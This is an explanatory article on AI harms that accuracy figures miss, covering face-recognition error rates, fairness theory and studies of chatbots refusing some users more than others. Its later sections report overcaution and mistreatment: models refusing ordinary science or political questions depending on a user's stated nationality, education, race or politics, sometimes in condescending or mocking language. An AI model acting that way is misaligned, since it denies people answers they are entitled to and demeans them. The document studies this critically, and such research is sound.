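# Refusal, stereotyping, surveillance, exclusion and lack of recourse as harms of AI systems beyond accuracy gaps

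## Accuracy gaps and the harms they can miss

Businesses and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank job applicants, price loans, match faces to police photographs and answer questions from the public. The most familiar way such a system can treat one social group worse than another is by making errors about that group more often, a difference called an accuracy gap. But a system that errs equally often about two groups may still refuse one group's requests more often, describe its members in stereotypes or watch them more closely. It may also shut the same people out of many services at once, or leave them no way to change or challenge a decision. Most of these harms are left out of the usual count of errors because of how that count works.

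### How evaluators count errors

Face verification is a simple first example because every comparison has a right answer. The software scores how alike the faces in two photographs are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner sets.

Two mistakes are possible. A false positive (FP) is a reported match between two different people. A false negative (FN) is a missed match between two photographs of one person. With TP for the correct matches and TN for the correct non-matches, the standard measures are:

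- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all comparisons that come out right
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of different-person pairs that the software wrongly matches
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects

A single accuracy figure combines false negatives and false positives. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 comparisons for each of two groups, half with pairs from the same person and half with pairs from different people, and the software gets 50 wrong in each group. Accuracy is 95% for both groups, but all 50 mistakes in one might be false negatives (a false negative rate of 10%) and all 50 in the other false positives (a false positive rate of 10%). Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has explained that a false negative on a phone is usually an inconvenience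 that a second try fixes, while a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. An accuracy gap can therefore be a difference between groups in how often a system is right, or in how often it makes a given kind of error.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. It does not make error rates equal across groups, because the same threshold can work very differently on different faces. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) shows that one algorithm, using the same threshold worldwide, produced a false match about once in 24,000 comparisons between men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 between men of the same ages born in Ghana.

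NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page on the institute's continuing tests, explains that the two errors also tend to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. They can occur when a picture of a dark-skinned person is under-exposed, for example, or when nobody tilts the camera for a very tall person. False positives occur even with good photographs, when an algorithm produces higher similarity scores for one group than for another. This can happen when the training images include too few faces from the higher-scoring group.

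Whether an accuracy gap has narrowed can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the example of software that errs on 2% of male faces and 4% of female faces. An improved version errs on 1% and 2%, which halves the difference from two percentage points to one but leaves the error rate for women at twice the rate for men.

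### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the historical model for this kind of audit. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that label a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so a product could score well overall on either and still perform poorly for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels.

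The products correctly classified 87.9% to 93.7% of the people in the whole set, which might have looked good enough to sell. But they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for at least 61% of the errors.

Picture quality could also have explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in resolution, lighting and pose and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's product made on that subset was on a darker-skinned woman.

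Face analysis has since become far more accurate, but its accuracy still differs between groups. Microsoft rebalanced its training data and quickly improved its results for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and found that three label sex from a face correctly 94% to 99% of the time. Face recognition, the separate task of establishing who someone is, still produces more false matches for some groups than for others. In NIST data from March 2025, the ten best systems wrongly matched West Africans about 23 times as often, on average, as Eastern Europeans. That ratio may overstate the gap in ordinary use, because cameras and labeling errors can differ between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation's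 writers that the racial differences it sees in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) still reports disparities in the institute's September 2026 results.

### The same system at 90% and at 72%

All of these figures are scores for answers. A chatbot can also refuse, meaning it declines to do what was asked, and an evaluator then has to decide how to score the refusal.

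Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests from each of two groups. It answers all 1,000 from group A and gets 900 right. It answers 800 from group B, gets 720 right, and refuses the other 200. If only answered requests count, accuracy is 90% for both groups and there is no gap. If refusals count as failures, the same results give an accuracy of 72% for group B (720 out of 1,000) and a gap of 18 percentage points.

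The stricter count is not necessarily the fairer one. If the model should have declined all 200 of the requests it refused, then those refusals were correct, group B's score is 920 out of 1,000 (92%), and the system looks slightly better for B than for A. Choosing between these three results requires reading the requests.

Elobaid counted refusals and unusable outputs as wrong answers. These occurred only in the audio tasks, where models also showed large differences between age groups, sexes and languages. The rule is defensible, since a user who gets no usable answer has not received the service. But a reader cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone how much of a gap comes from models mishearing people and how much from models not answering them, and the two problems would need different fixes.

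### What else an accuracy table leaves out

Accuracy scores do not measure how a system's outputs depict people. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measured how strongly vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, leaned towards "yes" when asked whether a pictured person had some personality trait. For people with the darkest skin tones, that leaning was above the overall average on more than 80% of the negative traits. A photograph of a stranger does not reveal the stranger's character, so these questions have no right answers against which to measure accuracy.

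A model can cause harm even when no individual output is objectionable. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that writes "he was a doctor". The sentence is harmless on its own, but if the model makes doctors male far more often than any other gender when nothing in the prompt calls for it, the pattern is harmful, and marking outputs one at a time will not find it.

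Error rates also don't measure how often a system is used on different groups. If two groups are the same size and the false positive rate is 1% for both, but police run 10,000 searches on one group and 1,000 on the other, they will wrongly flag about 100 people in the first and 10 in the second, despite there being no accuracy gap. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments that found such an imbalance, with officers more likely to stop African Americans and to run face recognition searches on them.

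An audit normally covers one system in one place. If several employers buy the same screening software, an applicant it wrongly rejects at one will probably be rejected at the others too. But each employer's accuracy table would look the same if the wrongful rejections fell on different applicants each time.

The table also leaves out what happens after an error. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after software matched his face to a grainy picture of a hooded man. He needed two years to clear his name. An error count would include this as one false positive, the same as a mistake corrected within hours. *Gender Shades* acknowledged this limit, stating that accountability should include ways to obtain redress, which it had not studied.

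Researchers have names for these omissions, but it is disputed whether a larger set of metrics could cover them all.

### Names for the harms

An allocative harm is an unfair loss of an opportunity, resource or service, such as a job, a loan or a welfare payment. A representational harm is caused by how a system depicts or addresses a social group, for example by stereotyping or demeaning it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits the distinction to 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford brought it to a wider audience that year in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at a major machine learning conference. She described allocative harms as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harms as slow to build up and hard to define formally.

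Harms that are easy to quantify can still go unmeasured. Rauh and colleagues classified 17 tests of harm in language models and found none that directly measured how resources or opportunities were distributed. The tests covered the text itself, not its later effects on loans and jobs. Most measured either how models portrayed groups or how well models performed for them.

The third established category is quality-of-service harm, in which a system works less well for some groups than for others. Of the three, it is the closest to an accuracy gap, but it includes more than the error rate. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) traces the name to work by Bird and colleagues. It also cites a study of speech recognition that found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black speakers described changing how they talk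 so that the software would understand them. If this works, the measured error rate may fall even though they still have to change how they talk.

Shelby and colleagues built a fuller taxonomy that includes many of these terms. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, coded every harm each one described, and merged the codes into five types.

| Type of harm | What goes wrong | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
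| Representational | A system reproduces unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as facts of nature |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Quality-of-service | A system performs worse for some groups | Alienation; increased labor; loss of service or benefit |
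| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people or communities | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
| Societal | Systems deepen inequality or destabilize institutions | Information, cultural, political and civic, socio-economic, and environmental harms |

The categories overlap, as Shelby and colleagues acknowledge. About 80% of the articles described more than one kind of harm, and one event can fall into several categories. If speech software mistranscribes a candidate's answers in a recorded job interview, for example, the candidate gets poor service and may also miss out on the job. Surveillance appears both as a privacy violation and among the political and civic harms. Refusal has no entry of its own, and the nearest fit is probably loss of service or benefit. The reviewers finished coding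 in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

The taxonomy mentions lack of remedy only briefly, under loss of agency, where it notes that profiling does more damage when people cannot contest or remedy the resulting decisions. This combines several things that a decision subject, the person a system makes a prediction or decision about, might want to do. Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing their own circumstances, as when a rejected borrower pays off a debt and applies again, though for some people no available change would alter the result. Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong to have it reversed, as the borrower might if the lender had recorded a debt that was never theirs. An appeal is a formal request that a decision be reviewed.

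## Is equal accuracy enough?

These examples suggest an argument against treating equal accuracy as proof of fair treatment:

1. A system can have equal error rates for two groups and still refuse, stereotype or watch one of them more, or leave its members with less chance of appeal.
2. Such treatment sets back people's interests or wrongs them, even where no prediction is mistaken.
3. So equal accuracy does not suffice for fair treatment.

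The conclusion is modest. Someone can accept it and still think that accuracy gaps are unfair and that closing them should come first.

### Equal error rates, unequal results

One example is enough to establish the first premise, and the 200 refused requests and the tenfold difference in face searches are both examples. There are mathematical limits to how far a careful audit can go by comparing several error rates at once, which a defender of accuracy testing might suggest in reply.

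Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. The software is 90% accurate for each of two groups of 1,000 people, with false positive and false negative rates of 10%. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 10% | 31% |

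A flag is about three times as likely to be wrong for someone in group B. Making flags equally reliable would mean making the error rates unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that this is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the software is perfect. The result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But by a different measure the scores were equally accurate for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

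A system can also be equally accurate for every group and still be barely accurate, just as a coin toss is right half the time for everyone. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, notes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Narayanan argues that such tools demean candidates by making them perform for a machine, and that employers use them mostly for low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centers. An audit of one product would miss that pattern, because people applying for better-paid jobs rarely have to take the test.

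The same error can harm one person more than another. Hoffmann (2019) points out in *Where fairness fails* that even when two groups face the same chance of a false flag, better-off people are more likely to have the time or money to contest it.

### Can every harm be restated as a metric?

One answer is that evaluators have chosen too few metrics. Each harm on the list could be measured as a gap between groups, such as in refusals per request, searches per resident or appeals won. This often works. For instance, counting refusals as failures gives developers a gap to fix.

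But this argument defends measurement in general, not equal accuracy. If an evaluator has to check search rates as well as error rates before calling a system fair, equal error rates are not enough. The remaining dispute is whether some longer list of metrics would be enough.

Each harm on such a list needs a baseline. For refusals, reading the requests usually provides one, since a harmless request deserves an answer whoever sends it. A baseline for police face searches is harder to set. Even if every match is correct, it is unclear whether search rates should be equal per resident in every neighborhood or follow reported crime, which may itself be higher where police look harder. The rates are easy to compare, but choosing a baseline requires deciding what the police owe each neighborhood.

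Measuring bias when a stereotype is statistically true requires first choosing a baseline, which is a moral decision. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women and a model calls nurses "she" nine times in ten, its output matches the national figures but is 40 percentage points away from an even split.

Whether a gap is unfair also depends on what the score is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tool that produces more false positives for Black prisoners than for white ones. That seems unfair to the Black prisoners if a high score keeps them in prison, but not if it gets them a helpful service.

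Some complaints involve no gap between groups. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg separated comparative complaints, that someone was treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones, that someone was treated worse than they ought to be. If an agency abolishes appeals, no group wins more appeals than another, but everybody has a non-comparative complaint. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed, a practice whose legitimacy is disputed for reasons other than race. In an earlier textbook, he and his co-authors concluded that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics, which can show that a decision-making system may be discriminatory but should not serve as targets. That seems right, and metrics are still very useful as diagnostics.

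### How much would better accuracy fix?

A more practical objection is that the worst documented harms begin with mistakes, so engineers should focus on reducing errors. Christopher Gatlin's wrongful jailing began with a false match. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Hellman (2020) argues that there is reason to suspect unfairness when the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, and that improving overall accuracy would lessen the problem.

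The potential gains are large. Narayanan cites Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions, in which algorithmic predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities also fell in the simulation.

However, better predictions do not settle how much risk justifies jailing someone. Narayanan also describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of specific crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Hypothetical choices are weak evidence, and another method might give a different threshold. But if the survey is even roughly right, courts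 could use a much more accurate risk score and still jail many people who should not be detained.

Improving accuracy helps with some harms more than others. It reduces wrongful rejections and the number of decisions that people need to challenge. It does little about stereotypes in open-ended writing, where there is often no correct answer. It may even make unequal surveillance worse, since police have more reason to use an accurate tool.

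Some exclusions also affect too few people to show up in an accuracy score. In the encyclopedia's hypothetical example, several borrowers named Jamila in the training data defaulted by chance, so a lending model learns to reject Jamilas. This is a quirk if one bank uses the model, but if every lender does, a creditworthy Jamila cannot borrow at all, while the model's overall accuracy barely changes. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that the moral problem is the exclusion, not the arbitrary rule.

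### Harms, hurts and wrongs

The second premise is too easy to satisfy if "harm" can mean anything people dislike. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define the word. Shelby and colleagues define it as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use. This definition is broad enough to include a moment's annoyance, but it fits poorly when software silently drops someone from the list of people who will see a job advertisement, because that person may have lost a good job without experiencing anything.

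Feinberg's account, which Diberardino and colleagues use, is stricter. A harm is a setback to an interest, and a person has an interest in something if how it goes makes them better or worse off. To be harmed, the person must be worse off than they would have been otherwise. Feinberg calls unpleasant experiences that do not impede an interest "hurts" or "offenses" rather than harms.

To wrong people, as distinct from harming them, is to treat them unjustly, in a morally indefensible way. In one of the paper's examples, an automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, which harms the employee but doesn't wrong them. In another, a hiring algorithm at company A rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group, but the applicant happily takes a job at company B and would have turned A down anyway. Company A has wronged this applicant, arguably without harming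 them.

These definitions give mixed results for the harms in the first premise. Refusing a harmless request sets back an interest if the user needed the answer and had no good substitute. If rewording the question once gets the answer, the refusal is closer to a hurt, though a user who must do this every day has a stronger claim to have been harmed. Repeated face searches can set back an interest in privacy even when every match is correct. Denying someone an appeal harms them if they would have won, and may wrong them even if they would have lost. A single stereotyped sentence is the hardest case because it may set back nobody's interests. A critic has to show that many such sentences together cause harm, or argue that stereotyping is wrong in itself.

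Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge faults in Feinberg's test. People who have adapted to poor treatment may not recognize a setback, and comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened misses a harm that prevented a greater one. The category of wrongs can also be too broad. One hospital algorithm used the cost of past care to estimate how sick patients were, and so gave Black patients too little extra help. Diberardino and colleagues count the white patients who benefited as wronged too, because the system treated them unjustly. It is hard to see what those patients could complain of. The Black patients have a much clearer claim that the system both harmed and wronged them.

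Someone who wrongs another person usually owes them more than someone who merely harms them, and may have to make reparation. Diberardino and colleagues advise developers to avoid wrongful harms first, then foreseeable systematic harms. This advice at least partly answers Bambauer and Zarsky's complaint in *Fair-Enough AI* that AI governance frameworks list many kinds of unfairness but give little guidance on choosing between them.

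### Justified differences and two theories of equality

A state that refuses driving licenses to anyone under 16 treats people unequally and sets back the interests of those it refuses, but few would call this unjust. The example comes from the publisher's description of Hellman's *When is Discrimination Wrong?* Airport security, by contrast, screens everyone's bags although passengers do not all pose the same risk, and many people think screening everyone makes it fair.

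So the second premise has to claim only that some of the unequal treatment lacks a good justification, which is enough for the conclusion. But a critic who finds a higher refusal rate or search rate for one group must still explain what is wrong with the difference. Philosophers offer two main kinds of explanation.

On a distributive view, what matters is who gets which benefits and burdens. Richard Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes one version, luck egalitarianism, which aims to remove as far as possible the effects of bad luck that people did nothing to bring on themselves. An age limit on driving does well by this standard because everyone who grows up spends the same number of years below it, but turning people away because of their race does badly.

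This view is attractive because it directs attention to what happens to people. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias encode the interests of decision-makers, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. A lender could be unbiased in that sense and still widen the racial wealth gap. Kasy proposes that researchers study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch adds that a selection procedure should impose proportionate burdens on individuals and fit within a just distribution overall. Equalizing error rates is not enough to meet either standard.

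Relational theories of equality start from how people stand towards one another. In *What is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) criticizes then-recent academic defenses of equality, including one that would require the state to support able-bodied surfers who are unwilling to work. Her main charge, according to Pomona College's course notes *Anderson on Equality* (2017), is that luck egalitarians try to define a kind of equality that is not important. Her alternative, "democratic equality", aims at a society whose members relate to each other as equals. For a relational egalitarian, an official who need not answer a citizen's objections puts that citizen in an inferior position, even if the decision was correct.

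Hellman's theory of discrimination is also relational, and it explains how treatment can wrong people without hurting them. Hellman (2014) argues in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean people, an act must express that they are less worthy of concern or respect, and whoever performs it must have the power to put them down. A school bus rule that sends teenagers to the back doesn't demean them, because no wider pattern of exclusion gives it that meaning. Racial segregation on buses in Montgomery, Alabama, did have that meaning, and the city had the power to enforce it. Rosa Parks defied the rule and may never have felt inferior, but Hellman argues that the city still demeaned her.

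This reasoning applies fairly naturally to software. Hellman holds that the meaning of a practice depends on its context and culture, not on what particular people take it to mean, so a critic doesn't have to show that a model or its developers despise anyone. The condition about power might also explain why a stereotype built into a widely used hiring product is worse than the same stereotype voiced by a stranger. The weakness is that people disagree about what a practice means. Hellman acknowledges such disagreement over single-sex schools, and auditors would face the same disputes over a chatbot's answers.

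Hoffmann objects that distributive thinking concentrates on rights, opportunities and resources and neglects the norms that determine who can use them. A building without wheelchair access excludes wheelchair users even if its owner hands out tickets fairly. She adds that compensation can make up for lost money but does little for an attack on someone's dignity, such as the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls". She would keep distribution as one part of justice rather than treat it as the whole.

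Both kinds of theory can condemn a bank that wrongly excludes people or an agency that ignores their appeals. They differ on a stereotype that deprives nobody of a job or a loan. To condemn it, a strictly distributive theorist needs evidence of some later effect, while Hellman needs only a convincing interpretation of what the stereotype expresses and who has the power behind it.

### Which harms researchers measure

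Published research focuses more on harms that are easier to count. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers that proposed ways to check AI systems against ethical principles. They sorted the measures by the five types of harm in Shelby and colleagues' earlier taxonomy.

| Type of harm | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% |
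| Societal | 205 | 25.9% |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | 6.7% |

The gap between 198 allocative measures and 104 representational ones is less reliable than it looks, because the reviewers classified each measure by how its paper framed it. Many papers compare errors or outcomes between groups, and the same calculation could count as allocative in one paper and representational in another. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures and then agreed on an approach, and the lead author coded most of the rest. The main search covered peer-reviewed computing papers from January 2017 to August 2023, so it missed most of the work on chatbots that followed the release of ChatGPT.

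None of the 16 groups of measures that the review describes is about refusals, recourse or appeals. Its privacy measures cover leaks and the identification of people in supposedly anonymous data, not how often a system searches for members of one group. The review also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as its model, to a harm that users later experienced.

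Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers with such criteria discussed what threshold to use. Rismani and colleagues note that practitioners often rely on rules of thumb. Under one such rule, a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's.

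## Refusals that depend on who is asking

A chatbot may answer a question from one person but refuse the same question from another. This is a form of differential refusal, in which refusal rates for otherwise identical requests vary with who asks or which group the request concerns. An identity cue is anything in the model's input that indicates who the user is, such as a stated profile, a name or a dialect.

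A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Evaluators therefore compare refusal rates over many requests. If the requests are harmless, every refusal is an over-refusal, and users with the higher refusal rate lose answers that others get. If the model should decline the requests, it wrongly answers more of them for users with the lower refusal rate, which is called harmful compliance. Some differences are justified, since a model may rightly refuse a 13-year-old something it would give an adult. This is one reason companies try to predict users' ages.

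### Changing the user but not the question

The standard test is based on audit studies, in which social scientists vary a signal such as the name on a job application and keep the rest the same. An evaluator asks a model the same set of questions with different identity cues, and usually with no cue as a control, and records whether the model answers each time.

A prompt with no biography is an imperfect control, because adding a biography makes the prompt longer and more conversational as well as identifying the user. Comparing two biographies that differ by one word is more informative.

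Evaluators can also look only at the requests whose result changes with the cue. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) does this with the measure (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of requests that go from answered to refused and *c* is the number that go from refused to answered. The measure runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means the changes are equally common in both directions. With 30 new refusals and 10 new answers it is 0.5, whether the test had 50 requests or 5,000, so readers also need the plain refusal rates. *PowerBench* also reports a check that swapped two politically neutral countries, which should make no systematic difference, and the swap had no effect beyond chance. Other tests could usefully include the same check.

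### Three chatbots in 2024

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. A response counted as a refusal if it picked none of the listed answers. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are now old, so the results are best treated as historical.

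| Share of questions refused, by user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused more often, and only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Neither trait alone made much difference, so an audit that started with an educated American user and changed one trait at a time would have missed the problem.

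The refused questions were ordinary. When the user's biography described a Russian villager with little schooling, Claude declined to say which bombs release much of their energy as heat, and offered to chat about fishing or folk music instead. When given no biography, it correctly answered "nuclear bombs". Claude also declined some questions about anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia.

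Claude's tone changed too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported condescending, patronizing or mocking language 43.74% of the time for less educated users, and less than 1% of the time for highly educated ones. The 43.74% is a share of Claude's refusals, not of all its responses, according to *Study*, a news article about the work from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. If the same share held for the less educated foreign users, about one in twenty of their questions drew a condescending refusal. However, not all the mocking language came in clear refusals. In one of the paper's examples, Claude correctly identifies a bar graph, but in imitation Russian English.

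Accuracy gaps and refusal gaps can occur separately. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when given a less educated user's biography than when given none, yet it almost never refused to answer those users. Claude's accuracy scores combine the two gaps because they count refusals as failures.

The main weakness is the biographies. A language model wrote most of those in the education and English tests, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. "Alexei" describes his village, his old car and his lack of schooling in broken English. His hobbies alone probably don't explain the refusals, since the less educated American, "Jimmy" from Texas, also fishes and repairs cars. But Alexei's biography differs from Jimmy's in both nationality and grammar, so the test cannot show which mattered. The highly educated foreigner with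 imperfect English did not face similar refusals.

### Political requests and football teams

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested requests that a model might or might not refuse, such as explaining how people cheat on tests or arguing for nationalizing major industries. These differ from science questions, which have right answers and rarely call for a refusal. They sent more than 225,000 requests, mainly to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Before each request, an invented user introduced themselves.

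Refusals varied most clearly with the user's politics. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative positions 76% of the time when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. It refused requests for liberal positions 68% of the time when the user was conservative and 40% when the user was liberal. It was therefore more likely to refuse users who wanted help understanding the other side than users who wanted support for their own.

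The model also seemed to infer users' politics from other details about them. Li and colleagues compared the pattern of refusals for each group with those for openly liberal and openly conservative users. Black, female and younger users got refusals more like those given to liberals. The more conservative an American football team's real fans were, the more the refusals given to users who supported that team resembled those given to conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

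GPT-3.5 also refused women's requests for restricted information more often than men's, and Asian Americans' requests more often than those of other ethnic groups. This evidence is weaker because some of these differences may come from the particular introductions used. ChatGPT wrote the introductions in sets of five. Li and colleagues compared two sets written for the same race and found a significant difference in how often GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information, but not in how often it refused political requests.

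None of these rates shows how often models refuse in everyday use. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 trial users. This selection makes differences easier to find but leaves out the many requests that a model answers for everyone. A lower refusal rate is also not always a benefit when the request is for help with cheating.

### Does the model matter more than the persona?

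In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. They tested 15 personas, based on gender, race, religion or disability, with 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. They also varied the wording of the prompts in nine ways.

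Average refusal rates were 1.37% for the logic task, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. The model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

This is a reason not to draw conclusions from one model, but it doesn't show that persona effects are harmless. The larger differences between chatbots don't help someone who uses only one. Some personas also drew far more refusals than others, with average refusal rates of 14.67% for "a Black person", 12.34% for "a White person" and 4.32% for "a man".

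However, the prompts asked how a persona, such as a Black person, would label a text, and the personas did not describe the users. A model that declines may be avoiding a stereotype about what Black people find offensive, and it has not refused a user because of who they are. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same models treat Black users.

### Stated identity and dialect

Few people announce their race before asking a question, but many write in a way that hints at it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two kinds of cue. They asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user said, for instance, "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others there was no biography, but the instruction was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or in Singlish, the colloquial English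 of Singapore. One of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, gave these results over 2,201 prompts per version:

| Identity cue | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 28.9% |
| States that he is White | 20.7% |
| States that he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| AAVE, no biography | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no biography | 0.8% |

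Stating any identity raised refusals sharply. Writing in a dialect led to far fewer refusals than stating an identity, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". But only Singlish had a lower refusal rate than standard English with no biography, and the rate for AAVE was slightly higher.

Most of the rise came from including any biography, since even the White one raised the rate from 4.5% to 20.7%. The further 8.2-point rise with the Black biography is better evidence of unequal treatment, because the two biography prompts differ by only one word.

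Nearly all of these refusals were mild. Only 38 of the 1,743 stated explicitly that the model could not or would not help. The others were mostly requests for clarification or for the rest of the prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is an unfinished sentence. Haq and Saldías reply that the sentences were the same in every version, so their wording cannot explain why the Black biography drew 630 such responses and the White one 440. That is a fair reply, and having to ask twice is a real burden, though a much smaller one than getting no answer. Explicit refusals were more common for the White biography (15) than for the Black one (7).

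### Tests of newer models

Some newer models still refuse certain users more often than others. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from national election surveys, preceded by invented user profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 25.5% of the time for conservatives, 16.2% for liberals and 11.9% for people described as politically neutral. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives 13.5% of the time and liberals 3.1%. For GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no trait changed the refusal rate by more than five percentage points. None of these four is its developer's most capable model.

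Gemini's result depends on what counts as a refusal. Even after repeated attempts, it gave a usable rating for only 59% of prompts with a profile. Most of the other responses were overviews of the issue that didn't choose a rating. Ratings were missing more often for conservatives (47%) than for liberals (37%), so an evaluator who counted missing ratings as refusals would find a ten-point gap. But a user might well prefer an overview, and a chatbot that won't take sides on abortion has not withheld much. The effect of the user's politics on whether Gemini chooses a rating still needs an explanation.

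Martorell and colleagues tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. Swapping the countries of the user and the person affected changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Models were more likely to refuse if either party came from China or one of its allies, including on comparison requests that shifted nobody's power. Claiming to be an AI agent had a bigger effect, roughly doubling the odds of refusal for requests about power. AI agents are not a social group, but the result shows that current models respond to a user's bare statement about who they are.

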